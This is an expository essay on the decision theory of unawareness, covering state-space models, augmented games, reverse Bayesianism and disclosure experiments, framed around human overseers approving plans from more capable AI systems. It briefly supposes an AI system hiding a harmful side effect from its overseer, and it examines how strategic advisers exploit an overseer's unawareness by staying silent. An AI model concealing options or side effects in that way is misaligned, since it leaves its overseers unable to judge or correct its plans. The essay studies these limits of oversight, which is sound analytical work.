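# Options an overseer would recognise once told, and options humans cannot evaluate even when shown

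## Not thinking of an option and not being able to judge it

People often have to approve work they could not have done themselves. A patient consents to a surgeon's plan, a town council votes on an engineer's bridge, and managers now accept or reject what artificial intelligence systems propose. The person deciding may end up with something worse than the best available option for two different reasons. She may never have thought of the better option, in which case telling her about it would solve the problem. Or she may have the full details of the better option in front of her and still be unable to tell whether it is any good.

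Economists and logicians study the failure to think of something, which they call unawareness. The inability to work something out is more a subject for computer science and, where understanding is at issue, philosophy. The phrase "unknown unknowns" tends to blur the two. The Unawareness Project, the economist Burkhard Schipper's research page, uses it for situations in which people "lack comprehension or even lack conception", such as choosing a profession or a spouse. The distinction matters a good deal for someone who has to supervise a system more capable than she is.

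### The terms

An *overseer* is the person or body who must accept or reject what a more capable system proposes, such as a homeowner deciding whether to approve a heating plan from an installer's software. The word has the same sense in AI safety. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an overseer who receives a plan from an AI system and asks the system for the plan's main side effects. An *option* is any action, plan, design, proof or other thing the overseer could choose or accept, from taking the bus to a sixty-page renovation plan.

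A person is *unaware* of something when she does not have it in mind at all, and *uncertain* about it when she has it in mind without knowing whether it holds. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, separates them with a story about a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit may come and take $20 off each share, but not whether it will. The buyer has never thought of a lawsuit. So the owner is uncertain about the lawsuit and the buyer is unaware of it. (The buyer, for her part, has in mind a possible innovation worth an extra $20 a share, which has never crossed the owner's mind.)

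A buyer who is unsure whether the firm will be sued can insist on a clause refunding $20 a share if it is, but a buyer who has never thought of lawsuits cannot ask for that clause. As *Partial Awareness* (2018) notes of contracts in general, she cannot put into words the difference between what she wants and what she might get. Unawareness is also different from being wrong. A buyer who declares that nobody will ever sue the firm may be badly mistaken, but she has lawsuits in mind, and *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) counts such overconfident people as aware.

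*Disclosure* means naming or showing an option to someone who did not have it in mind. *Explanation* means giving them facts, concepts or reasons that bear on whether the option is good. In Franke and de Jager's *The Relevance of Awareness*, a baker called Bob is planning a chocolate cake for Alice's birthday. The cake is worth 1 to him if she likes chocolate cake, 0.5 if she doesn't, and −5 if the eggs are off. Telling Bob "You could make shortbread instead" is a disclosure, and adding "Shortbread doesn't need eggs" is an explanation.

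Shortbread is worth 0.4 to Bob whatever happens. While he assumes the eggs are fresh, learning about it doesn't change his decision, because even an unwanted cake is better. Learning about it can change his decision once he doubts the eggs. If Alice is certain to like chocolate cake, shortbread becomes the better choice when the chance of bad eggs exceeds one in ten. Franke and de Jager conclude that, in general, naming a new action matters to a decision only when that action becomes the single best one.

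Finally, to *evaluate* an option is to work out, with the time and abilities one has, whether it serves one's ends. A commuter can evaluate two routes home in a few seconds, but some choices that look just as simple are harder. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game that pays a player $10 for saying correctly whether a given number is prime, takes $10 for a wrong answer, and pays $1 for saying nothing. If the number is very long, most people will probably take the dollar, because finding the answer would take more effort than it is worth. The dollar is the better choice for anyone less than 55 percent sure of the answer. The player can list every option and say what each pays in every case, but she still can't tell which is best.

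### One choice, worked twice

Suppose an overseer managing the refit of a hospital wing is comparing plan A, worth 5 to her, with plan B, worth 7. A planning system has also found plan C, worth 10, but nobody has told her about it, so she picks B.

Suppose C is a supplier she never thought of, a firm two towns away that sells the same fittings for less. The system names the firm. She looks at the price list, sees the 10, and switches from B to C. Being told about C gains her 3, and she needs nothing else from the system.

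Now let C be a schedule of 4,000 interlocking steps. The system shows her the whole schedule, and she understands each line (for example, "fit the ducts after the wiring inspection, four to nine days"). But the schedule's value depends on how the steps affect one another, and she can only say that this value is between −20 and 10.

If every step took a fixed time, the finishing time would be the total time of the longest chain of steps from start to end, which a laptop can find at once. *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization* (2021) notes that when the times vary, computing the expected finishing time is "#P-hard". This means it is at least as hard as counting problems for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Even if each step could only be on time or late, 4,000 steps would allow two to the power of 4,000 combinations, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

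An overseer with good software could still narrow her range of estimates for the finishing date considerably. *Project Makespan Estimation* (2017) reports a trial on twenty networks of 135 activities each, in which the standard quick method was off by an average of 24 percent. A better approximation was off by an average of 2.42 percent and took under a second. The example assumes that she has no such software, or that the value of C depends on things the software leaves out, such as what happens to patients when two wards close in the same week.

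On most ways of weighing the schedule's possible values, she makes the same choice after disclosure as before. If she treats every value between −20 and 10 as equally likely, C is worth −5 on average and she keeps B. She also keeps B if she goes by the worst case. If she thinks the system is either right about the 10 or disastrously wrong, with the true value at −20, then C beats B only if she is more than 90 percent confident in the system. With a probability *p* of 10 and 1 − *p* of −20, C's expected value is 30*p* − 20, which exceeds B's value of 7 only when *p* is above 0.9.

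Disclosure took her from being unaware of C to being uncertain about it, and an uncertain person can look for help. If C is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, a perfectly reliable check would be worth 1.5 to her, since half the time it would let her get 10 instead of 7. No check could be worth more than 3. An explanation that raised the bottom of her range from −20 to 8 would be enough for her to choose C, even if she never learned its exact worth, because any plan worth at least 8 beats B.

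Before the system speaks, an onlooker sees the overseer choose B whether C is the supplier or the schedule. He would see the same thing if she had found the schedule months ago and given up on it. Economists face a similar difficulty when they study purchases. They usually infer that a buyer prefers what she bought to what she left on the shelf, but *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that she may never have noticed the other item. The paper shows that, under its assumptions, if removing an item she did not buy changes what she buys, she must have noticed that item. This test doesn't help here, because the overseer still picks B when C is removed, whether she had never heard of C or had looked at it and turned it down.

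Schipper's *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) argues that choices can distinguish a person who is unaware of an event from one who treats it as impossible. Roughly, someone who thinks a lawsuit is impossible will gladly bet against it, whereas someone who has never thought of lawsuits sees no value in betting either way. The onlooker could offer the overseer such a bet, but would have to mention the lawsuit to do so. In practice, the simplest way to find out which kind of gap an overseer has is to disclose the option and watch what she does, which also ends any unawareness.

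### Three questions to ask of a missed option

For any option, we can ask whether the overseer could have conceived it, whether she would see its worth once someone named it, and whether she would see it after an explanation of feasible length. Fritz and Lederman (2016) come close to these questions in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, where they distinguish three senses of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it.

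People sometimes fail to think of an option through simple inattention. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory had not attended to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night. He had every concept he needed, so Holmes only had to point it out. Other options are harder to reach because people lack the concepts to think of them. Karni and Viero mention HIV and the structure of DNA as discoveries that people could not have imagined, or had no language to describe, before they made them. If someone had advised a blood bank in 1975 to "screen your donors for HIV", the staff would not have understood the option until they were taught what HIV was.

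The supplier and schedule cases differ in whether the overseer can see an option's worth once it is named. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker remarked that with riddles, and with many serious problems, one often needs only to think of the right solution to see that it is right. *Now that you mention it, I wonder* (de Jager, 2009) quotes this remark and adds an everyday example. Walt has looked for his keys in his pockets, on the nail behind the door and on the table by the phone. When Pat asks whether he left them in the car, he slaps his forehead and runs outside. If she had asked about his pockets, he would have said he'd already looked there. Walt was searching neither place when Pat spoke, but he reacts differently to a place he had never considered than to one he had ruled out.

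The keys turned out to be in the dishwasher. Walt was still right to run to the car, because it was a likely place and looking there took little effort. Recognising an option's worth once someone names it means seeing that it is a good bet given what one knows, even though it may fail.

The third question arises only when naming the option has not been enough, and the answer can go either way. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, imagine a contract that prints a 10,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the printed number's factors. A seller who made the number by multiplying two primes knows which digits pay. The buyer can read the whole contract but cannot tell what to offer for it, because no published method would factor a number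 of that size in a reasonable time. The explanation she needs is short, since the seller only has to give her the two primes. Her computer can then confirm that they are prime and that their product is the printed number, and she can price the contract by estimating how likely the unemployment rate is to match a digit that pays.

The buyer is worse off in the same researchers' more realistic case. A bank sells many securities built from pools of mortgages, and it can secretly concentrate the bad mortgages in a few of them. Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives* describes the result as a booby trap "hiding in plain sight". The buyer can inspect every pool, but finding the trap means solving a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, wrote in reply to a reader that nobody knows of a short proof that such a trap is absent,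 so even an honest bank would struggle to reassure a buyer. He also conceded that he and his colleagues had not thoroughly studied the derivatives actually on the market, so it is unclear how often real buyers face this problem.

What counts as "feasible" depends on the overseer, her tools and her deadline. A team with a month might be able to check the 4,000 steps when one manager with an afternoon could not. The hardest cases include a chess position, where a player knows every legal move but not what follows from them, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof came out as about 17 million lines of code without a human-readable paper.

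These answers limit what transparency can do. If the overseer would recognise C once she heard of it, then requiring the system to list the options it has found solves nearly all of the problem, and an omission from the list is a serious matter. With the schedule, she already has all 4,000 lines, so requiring the system to disclose its plan would give her nothing new. Looking inside the system might still help her. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expresses the hope that an overseer who knew everything the system knows would catch it hiding a harmful side effect. That would tell her whether the system is honest about C, which is useful to know, but an honest system can be wrong. The paper gives the example of a system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, where the cause of the harm lies in the world and not in the system.

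Approval also means something different in the two cases. When she approves the supplier, her answer depends on what the supplier is worth, and she would have said no if the price list had shown a 4. This is *informed approval*, which is based on the approver's own evaluation. If she approves the schedule on the system's word, she would also have approved a schedule worth −20. This is *deferential approval*, which is based on trust in a checker, a procedure or a track record. It can be reasonable. If the system is right about such schedules 95 times in 100, and the other five turn out at −20, C is worth 8.5 on average and she should choose it over B. But the case for C then depends entirely on the 95% figure, which she can't improve by rereading the schedule.

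## What models of awareness assume happens when someone is told

The overseer of the hospital refit switched plans when she heard about the cheaper supplier, but stuck with plan B when she saw the 4,000-step schedule. Most formal models of awareness cannot represent the second reaction, because they assume that a person who becomes aware of something immediately sees what follows from it. The assumption comes from economists' usual way of modelling knowledge, whose difficulties with unawareness emerged in the 1990s.

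### Why the ordinary model has trouble with unawareness

The ordinary model begins with a list of *states*, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An *event* is a set of states, so "somebody sues the firm" is the set of all states in which somebody sues it. In each state, the person considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it holds in all of them.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) apply this model to a Sherlock Holmes joke in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*. Holmes mentions the dog that barked and the cat that howled in the night, and Watson objects that neither animal made a sound. Holmes has inferred that nobody broke in, because a man would have made the dog bark and a dog would have made the cat howl. There are three states: a man broke in, a dog broke in, or nobody did. In the first two, Watson hears a noise and knows what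 happened. In the third, he hears nothing, doesn't realise what the silence implies, and still thinks all three states are possible.

When nobody has broken in, Watson doesn't know whether a man has. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, since for all he can tell, a man has broken in and he has learned this from the barking. Several economists had suggested that this double ignorance could represent unawareness. But in the model, Watson is unaware of the human intruder in exactly the states where nobody broke in, so his being unaware and nobody breaking in are the same event. Watson never works out that nobody broke in, but he always knows that he hasn't worked it out, which makes him aware of that event. He is therefore aware of being unaware of the human intruder, which makes no sense, because a person can reasonably suspect that there is something she hasn't thought of but can't have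 in mind which thing it is.

Dekel and his co-authors then ask whether any ordinary model could do better. They impose three conditions, which look like this for a buyer who has never thought of lawsuits:

- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of the lawsuit, she doesn't know that there will be one, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of the lawsuit.
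- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of the lawsuit, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They combine these with *necessitation*, a standard assumption that a person knows any event that holds in every state, such as "either there will be a lawsuit or there won't".

Suppose the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of her own unawareness. Plausibility then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of the lawsuit. But by KU introspection, she doesn't know in any state that she is unaware of it. Necessitation says she knows whatever is true in every state, so she must know that she doesn't know she is unaware of the lawsuit. This contradicts what plausibility implied, so she can't be unaware of the lawsuit or, by the same argument, of anything else.

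Let *U*(*E*) be the states in which she is unaware of *E*, *K*(*F*) the states in which she knows *F*, and Ω the set of all states. Then *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))) = ¬*K*(Ω). By necessitation, ¬*K*(Ω) is empty, so *U*(*E*) is empty too.

Giving up necessitation alone doesn't fix the model, because economists also usually assume that anyone who knows something knows whatever it implies. Every event implies Ω, so a buyer who fails to know Ω because she overlooked one lawsuit would know nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's and the buyer's descriptions of how the world might be. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits doesn't have descriptions in mind that settle whether there will be one.

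Fritz and Lederman object that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, even states that are there only to represent what the person considers possible. They construct an ordinary three-state model in which the conditions hold in the state that represents the actual situation, and the person in that state is unaware of something. They also doubt the plausibility condition when unawareness means inattention. Most people know that there are more than four stars in the universe, but few were attending to the number of stars before someone mentioned it. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the result to necessitation instead and proposes a revised version that allows unawareness. These replies suggest that "preclude" in the 1998 title was too strong. Most later work still accepted the result and changed the states in the model.

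A footnote in the 1998 paper matters more for an overseer, because it limits unawareness to failing to foresee a possibility, as opposed to knowing of it without understanding it. A doctor fifty years earlier had not foreseen AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. Plausibility is reasonable for the doctor before the question and unreasonable afterwards. It is also unreasonable for an overseer with a 4,000-step schedule on her desk, who knows that she doesn't know what the schedule is worth. The theory therefore applies to options she hasn't foreseen but not to options she can't evaluate.

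### Smaller and larger vocabularies

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single list of states with several, ordered by how rich a vocabulary each uses. With two concepts, a lawsuit and an innovation, there are four lists.

| Concepts in mind | States on the list |
|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | Both happen; only the lawsuit; only the innovation; neither |
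| Lawsuit | Lawsuit; no lawsuit |
| Innovation | Innovation; no innovation |
| Neither concept | One state, with no mention of either |

Erasing a concept turns a state on a more detailed list into a state on a less detailed one. For example, erasing the concept of a lawsuit turns "a lawsuit but no innovation" into "no innovation".

The lawsuit happens in three of the nine states, doesn't happen in three, and isn't mentioned in the remaining three. A buyer who has never thought of lawsuits considers only two states possible, "innovation" and "no innovation", although the true state is one of the four that specify both whether there is an innovation and whether there is a lawsuit. She doesn't know that there will be a lawsuit, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.

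The three conditions and necessitation no longer contradict each other, because "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" now holds only in the six states whose vocabulary includes lawsuits. The buyer's two states are not among them, so she can fail to know this while still knowing everything that holds in all nine.

Heifetz and his co-authors use the model to explain how the owner and the buyer in Schipper's story of the firm could trade. In their version the firm is worth 100 Taler, the innovation would raise that by 10, and the lawsuit would lower it by 10. The buyer therefore values the firm at 100 or 110, and the owner values it at 90 or 100. Both are keen to trade at 100, and their willingness is common knowledge. This could not happen in an ordinary model with equally strong assumptions about knowledge. If someone mentions lawsuits to the buyer, she moves up to the list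 with four states. If she thinks a lawsuit and an innovation are equally likely, the firm is worth 100 to her on average and she no longer has a reason to buy it.

Within her own vocabulary the buyer is close to an ideal reasoner. She knows everything that follows from what she knows, and when she is aware of a question but doesn't know the answer, she knows that she doesn't. Unawareness in this model is "the lack of conception, not the lack of knowledge". For example, the paper says that mathematicians today are unaware of the proof techniques of tomorrow. Taken literally, the model implies that a mathematician who heard of a new technique would immediately know everything that followed from combining it with her existing knowledge. A real mathematician would probably need months to work out its uses.

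### A game before and after disclosure

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a small game. Player A moves first and can go down, which ends the game, or across, which gives player B a turn. B can then go down or across.

| A's move | B's move | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | None | 1 | 1 |
| Across | Down | 2 | 3 |
| Across | Across | 0 | 2 |

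Suppose A has never thought of B's move down. A then expects to get 1 from going down and 0 from going across, so A goes down and each player gets 1.

Now someone tells A that B can go down. A works out that B, if given the turn, would go down to get 3 rather than 2. A therefore goes across and gets 2 instead of 1, while B gets 3 instead of 1. The payoffs and available moves are the same as before, and the outcome differs only because A is now aware of B's move.

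Halpern and Rêgo describe this with one game tree for the modeller, who sees every move, and another for each game that some player at some point takes to be the real one. They call these *augmented games* because each tree also records which sequences of moves the player to move is aware of. A rule links each decision point to the tree that the player there believes is the real game. In the example, the modeller's tree includes B's move down, but before the disclosure the rule links A's decision point to a smaller tree without it.

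An equilibrium in this framework is a set of plans in which each player does as well as possible in the game tree she believes in, given what the others do. The framework treats the A who has heard of B's move and the A who hasn't as separate players, because nobody can plan for learning something she has never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo prove that an equilibrium always exists, and they don't restrict how a player's plan after a discovery relates to her plan before it.

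A's best move also depends on which moves A thinks B is aware of. Suppose A knows that B can go down but thinks there is a probability *p* that B has never thought of it. If B goes down whenever he is aware of that move, going across is worth 2(1 − *p*) to A, which exceeds the 1 A gets from going down only when *p* is less than a half. There is also an equilibrium in which A goes down whatever *p* is, because A expects B to go across even if he is aware of the move down. B then never gets a turn, so A never finds out whether that expectation was right.

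A player's unawareness can't be modelled by deleting the moves he doesn't know about and analysing what is left. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) explains why with an example of two friends choosing a concert. Both would do well at a Mozart concert in a distant town, but the second friend can get there only if the first lends him her car. If she keeps the car, he can infer that she is hoping for something even better for herself, the Bach concert, and he goes to Bach too. If the Mozart concert is instead in their own town but he has never heard of it, she can keep him away by not mentioning it. He learns nothing from her silence, because he doesn't realise there was anything to mention.

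People also discover moves by watching others make them. In Schipper (2021), *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent, and she knows of only two actions the agent could take. She delegates, and the agent takes a third action that pays him 10 and leaves her with nothing. The next time, she knows about that action and does the job herself, which shows that a discovery can lead someone to reject an option that used to look good.

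### What happens to the old beliefs

Ordinary learning removes possibilities. A manager who hears that the plumber has arrived rules out the cases in which he hasn't and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Becoming aware of something adds possibilities, and their probability has to be taken from the old ones. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the person scales down all her old probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios don't change.

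Their account covers the discovery of new outcomes and of new actions. Columbus, they suggest, had considered reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a new continent. Suppose an adviser at the Spanish court had considered only turning back, with probability 0.75, and reaching India, with probability 0.25. Someone then mentions that there might be an unknown continent, and he gives that a probability of 0.6. He divides the remaining 0.4 in the same three-to-one ratio as before, giving 0.3 to turning back and 0.1 to reaching India.

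Karni and Vierø derive this rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that a discovery doesn't change her preference between two actions that differ only in the cases she already had in mind. The rule does not determine the 0.6. They reply, fairly, that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either.

The Columbus example also shows why someone might reject the rule. A continent between Spain and India would make it harder to reach India by sailing west, so the adviser has good reason to change his three-to-one odds as well. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the theory so that a discovery can rule out cases the person had thought possible.

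Learning of a new action has a different effect from learning of a new outcome. In this theory, a state is a list of what each available action would lead to. If plans A and B can each finish on time or late, there are four states. When the overseer hears of plan C, which can also finish on time or late, each state splits in two, making eight. The rule preserves her odds among the original four, so her beliefs about A and B stay the same. But it doesn't determine how she should divide each state's probability between C finishing on time and C finishing late, so it leaves her opinion of C open.

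### An assumption about ability

After a disclosure, the person has a larger set of possibilities in mind, and on Karni and Vierø's account she keeps her old odds among the original possibilities. The models also assume that she can reason faultlessly about the larger set from the start. Nothing in the theorems supports this assumption about her abilities.

The assumption enters each model at a different point. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper build it into their definition of knowledge, under which a person knows whatever her knowledge implies. Halpern and Rêgo build it into their definition of equilibrium, which requires a player to find her best plan in whatever game tree she now believes in. Karni and Vierø assume that at every level of awareness the person has definite probabilities and maximises expected utility. They say their approach attributes unawareness to "the limitation of language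 rather than to the power of reasoning". Even *Unawareness of Theorems*, which is about people who miss mathematical facts, assumes that they are otherwise rational.

In Halpern and Rêgo's first game the assumption is harmless, because A only has to compare 3 with 2 and then 2 with 1. But suppose B's move down led to sixty further moves by each player, and the payoffs were 2 and 3 only if both played those moves well. Telling A about the move would add the whole continuation to A's tree, and under the definition of equilibrium A would still find the best plan. A real player who saw the whole tree might fail to work out where the move led, and take the safe 1.

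In Karni and Vierø's theory, the overseer could reason faultlessly and still be badly wrong about the 4,000-step schedule. Her beliefs could be consistent while she gives it a low probability of success and sensibly keeps plan B. The assumption of faultless reasoning is more demanding in models where she knows whatever follows from what she knows. If the steps and their odds determine what the schedule is worth to her, then in those models she knows its worth as soon as she has read them.

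The assumption makes sense for a theorist who wants to isolate the effect of unawareness, since everything else should then be held fixed, including how well people reason. But it means that these models are not evidence that disclosure is enough. When disclosure solves the whole problem in such a model, it does so partly because the modeller left out the other way to miss a good option, which is being unable to evaluate it even when shown. Halpern and Rêgo notice this gap when they mention chess, where players know the possible moves but not all their consequences.

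### Never having thought of it and being sure it won't happen

Someone who has never thought of lawsuits behaves differently from someone who is sure there won't be one, as the bet on a lawsuit showed. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper makes this difference precise in response to a referee who wondered whether being unaware of an event was the same as giving it a probability of zero.

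The test uses *null* events. An event is null for someone if changing what she would receive in that event never affects her choices. If she is certain that nobody will sue, a lawsuit is null for her, because she doesn't care what a contract gives her in that case. The absence of a lawsuit can't also be null, because she is certain of it and cares what she gets then. Schipper proves that, in his framework, a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null for her.

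He illustrates the test with three contracts for buying a firm. Under the first, the buyer bears the cost of any lawsuit, and under the second the seller does. The third is like the second, except that the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain that nobody will sue is indifferent between the first two contracts but prefers the second to the third, because she expects to make the extra payment. A buyer who is certain that somebody will sue is indifferent between the second and third but prefers either to the first. Only a buyer who has never thought of lawsuits is indifferent among all three. A buyer who had thought of them would have to assign zero probability both to a lawsuit and to no lawsuit, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to one.

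As with the bet, drawing attention to the lawsuit would spoil the test, so Schipper imagines long legal documents in which people miss things. He concedes that if reading a contract makes the buyer aware of everything in it, her choices reveal much less. A buyer who reads every clause but ignores any legal language she can't follow would also treat the three contracts as equal. So although the test distinguishes an unaware person from a certain one, anyone using it on an overseer could mistake an overseer who can't understand the clause for one who has never thought of it.

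The difference between unawareness and certainty matters when advice comes without an explanation. In another example from Heifetz and colleagues, a decision maker must choose policy 0 or policy 1, and an adviser who knows the true situation can say only "0" or "1". Both lose 1 if she chooses the wrong policy, and the adviser loses a further 10 if he recommends the wrong one. She believes policy 0 is the right one, and the adviser says "1".

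If she had considered the other situation and given it a probability of zero, she reasons that the adviser would not pay 10 to mislead her, concludes that she was wrong, and chooses policy 1. If she has never thought of it, she can't make sense of the advice, so she decides that the adviser has behaved irrationally and sticks with policy 0. She might also invent an explanation, such as a situation in which his interests are opposed to hers, and stick with policy 0 for that reason. An overseer who receives a bare recommendation from a planning system could go wrong in the same ways. If the system recommends moving the generators to the roof and she has never thought of floods, she may well conclude that it has malfunctioned.

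### Suspecting that something is missing

Real overseers often suspect that they are missing something, unlike the unaware person described so far. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a *virtual move*, a move that a player believes someone can make although she can't say what it is. She includes it in her own game tree with her best guess at what would follow, which may be only a guess at the payoffs. The move may be an opponent's or her own, and it may not actually exist. In their example, a country at war becomes more willing to make peace because it suspects that its enemy has a technology it can't conceive of.

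Suppose that in their first game A has never thought of B's move down but suspects that B can do something other than go across. If A guesses that this unknown move would give A 1.5 and B more than 2, A expects B to use it and so goes across. The move actually gives A 2, so the guess is wrong, but it still leads A to the right choice. Had A guessed 0.5, A would have gone down and got 1. If A is unsure whether B has such a move, and expects to get 0 if B does not, then with a guess of 1.5 A should go across only if the chance that the move exists is above two in three.

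A virtual move therefore lets an overseer include her suspicion in the decision, but she has to get the numbers for it from outside the model, perhaps from experience. If four of the planning system's last twenty reports included a worthwhile option that was new to her, a one-in-five chance is a sensible first guess for the next report.

With that guess she can decide whether to wait. Suppose plan B is worth 7 to her, as before, and she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that another week of searching would turn up a supplier worth 10. The search would gain her 3 one time in five, or 0.6 on average, so she should wait if the delay costs her less than that. She can also ask the system what else it has considered, which is useful to someone who is unaware because she can ask without having a particular option in mind.

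Someone who can't wait can prepare for surprises without naming them. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2021) describes a baker, Alice, who has agreed to deliver goods to Bob's coffee shop on Monday for a price of 5. She normally gets only 2 if she delivers on Tuesday, but the contract lets her deliver then and still receive 5 if something unforeseen and beyond her control prevents the Monday delivery. Alice doesn't know that roadworks have given the Monday delivery a one-in-two chance of failing. If it fails, she has to bake twice at a total cost of 6, so the clause reduces her loss from 4 to 1, even though neither she nor Bob had roadworks in mind when they signed.

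The clause is worth much more to Alice if someone tells her about the roadworks before she starts baking. She can then invoke it straight away, bake once on Tuesday at a cost of 2 and earn 3. An overseer could protect herself by approving the refit on condition that work stops if anything happens that wasn't in the plan she saw. Like Alice's clause, this would limit the damage from a surprise, but it wouldn't give her a better plan.

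Waiting and asking can find the overseer a better schedule, but the gain of 0.6 assumes that she would recognise it. If the week's search turns up another schedule she can't evaluate, she will probably stay with plan B and will have lost the week.

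## Whether the better-informed party will tell

So far the planning system has named the cheaper supplier as soon as it found one. An adviser with its own interests may prefer to keep quiet, leaving an unaware overseer no better off. Economists have a well-known argument that people with good information will volunteer it even when no rule requires them to, but it depends on the listener knowing what she has not been told.

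### Why silence counts against a seller

Suppose a seller's goods have quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and only the seller knows which. He can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but he can't lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect, so at first they pay a silent seller 2.5.

A seller with quality 4 gets 4 by proving it and 2.5 by staying silent, so he proves it. Buyers who realise this conclude that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and they pay him only 2. The seller with a 3 therefore proves his quality too, as he would have even at 2.5. Buyers then conclude that a silent seller has a 1 or a 2 and pay him 1.5, so the seller with a 2 also speaks, which leaves only the seller with a 1 silent.

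Economists call this process *unraveling*, and it goes back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (2021), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper prove a version in which sellers can also be vague. A seller might prove only that the quality is somewhere from 2 to 4. The buyer then treats it as a 2, because a seller with a 3 or a 4 would have proved more. The result requires that every seller be able to prove his exact quality. It also requires some caution from the buyer, who could otherwise see "2 to 4" and assume a 4.

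Buyers in laboratories are often not that cautious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that they trusted silence too much, and that sellers therefore didn't always disclose. When the experimenters told participants after each round what the silent sellers had been hiding, behaviour slowly converged to full unraveling. Sellers can also fail to follow the reasoning. Nearly all of them disclosed when Benndorf, Kübler and Normann made it easier by letting them decide in sequence and keeping the cost of disclosure low. So real people can reach the predicted outcome, but they may need practice or a simple setting.

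### Silence about something the buyer has never thought of

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* gives the example of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but reports only its New York results to investors. An investor who knows about the Boston business can suspect that it is doing badly, but to one who has never heard of it, the report looks complete.

*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) gives the example of a restaurant owner who knows the restaurant's rating and a customer who doesn't know that ratings exist. An owner with a below-average rating can leave it unmentioned without lowering the customer's opinion of the food, just as one friend could keep the other away from the Mozart concert by not mentioning it.

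Heifetz and his co-authors show where unraveling breaks down, using an example in which goods vary in quality and in one other feature. Li and Schipper later put numbers on this example for an experiment. Quality is 2 or 3, and the feature is either *a* or *b*. Feature *a* makes a high-quality item better and a low-quality item worse. The seller wants to sell as many units as possible, and the buyer wants more units the better the goods are.

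| Quality and feature | Units the buyer wants if she knows both | Units she wants if she knows the quality and has never thought of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 with *a* | 1 | 2 |
| 2 with *b* | 2 | 2 |
| 3 with *b* | 3 | 3 |
| 3 with *a* | 4 | 3 |

If the buyer has the feature in mind, this is the earlier example with four levels of quality, and she learns everything. If a seller tells her "quality 2" and says nothing about the feature, she reasons that a seller with *b* would have said so to sell a second unit. She concludes that this seller must have *a*, and she buys one unit.

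If she has never thought of the feature, she can't take that step, because it requires her to imagine a seller with *b* who would have spoken up. She hears "quality 2", believes she knows everything relevant, and buys two units. The seller with quality 2 and feature *a* therefore keeps quiet and sells one more unit than he would have otherwise. Only the seller with quality 3 and feature *a* gains by mentioning the feature.

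She can still be suspicious about quality, and will assume a 2 if the seller says "2 or 3". *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) finds a similar split in a seller's incentives. When bidders already know which characteristics of an item matter, the auctioneer does best by telling them everything about those characteristics. Whether to mention a new characteristic is a harder decision, because bidders who overlook it misjudge their chances of winning and will pay too much to enter.

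### The experiment

In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) tested whether people behave this way, using one American and two Chinese samples. The screens in their *Online Appendix for “Disclosure under Unawareness”* (2025) show how the experiment worked. For fifteen rounds, sellers sent messages about a single dimension of quality and buyers chose how many units to buy. The feature appeared in round 16, the last.

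In the control treatment, both players learned about the feature before the seller sent a message. In the unawareness treatment only the seller did, and he could choose whether to bring it up. Mentioning it in any way showed the buyer a description of the feature and the full table of payoffs. These are the buyer's payoffs in yuan in the Chinese samples:

| Units bought | 2 with *a* | 2 with *b* | 3 with *b* | 3 with *a* |
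|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

Messages could be vague but not false. A seller with a 2 and feature *a* could choose from ten. Two, "2" and "2 or 3", left the feature out. The other eight ranged from the exact truth to a list of all four combinations. If he said "2" and the buyer bought two units, she earned 16 instead of the 28 she would have earned from one. She learned from her screen only after the round that there had been a feature and that the seller had chosen not to mention it.

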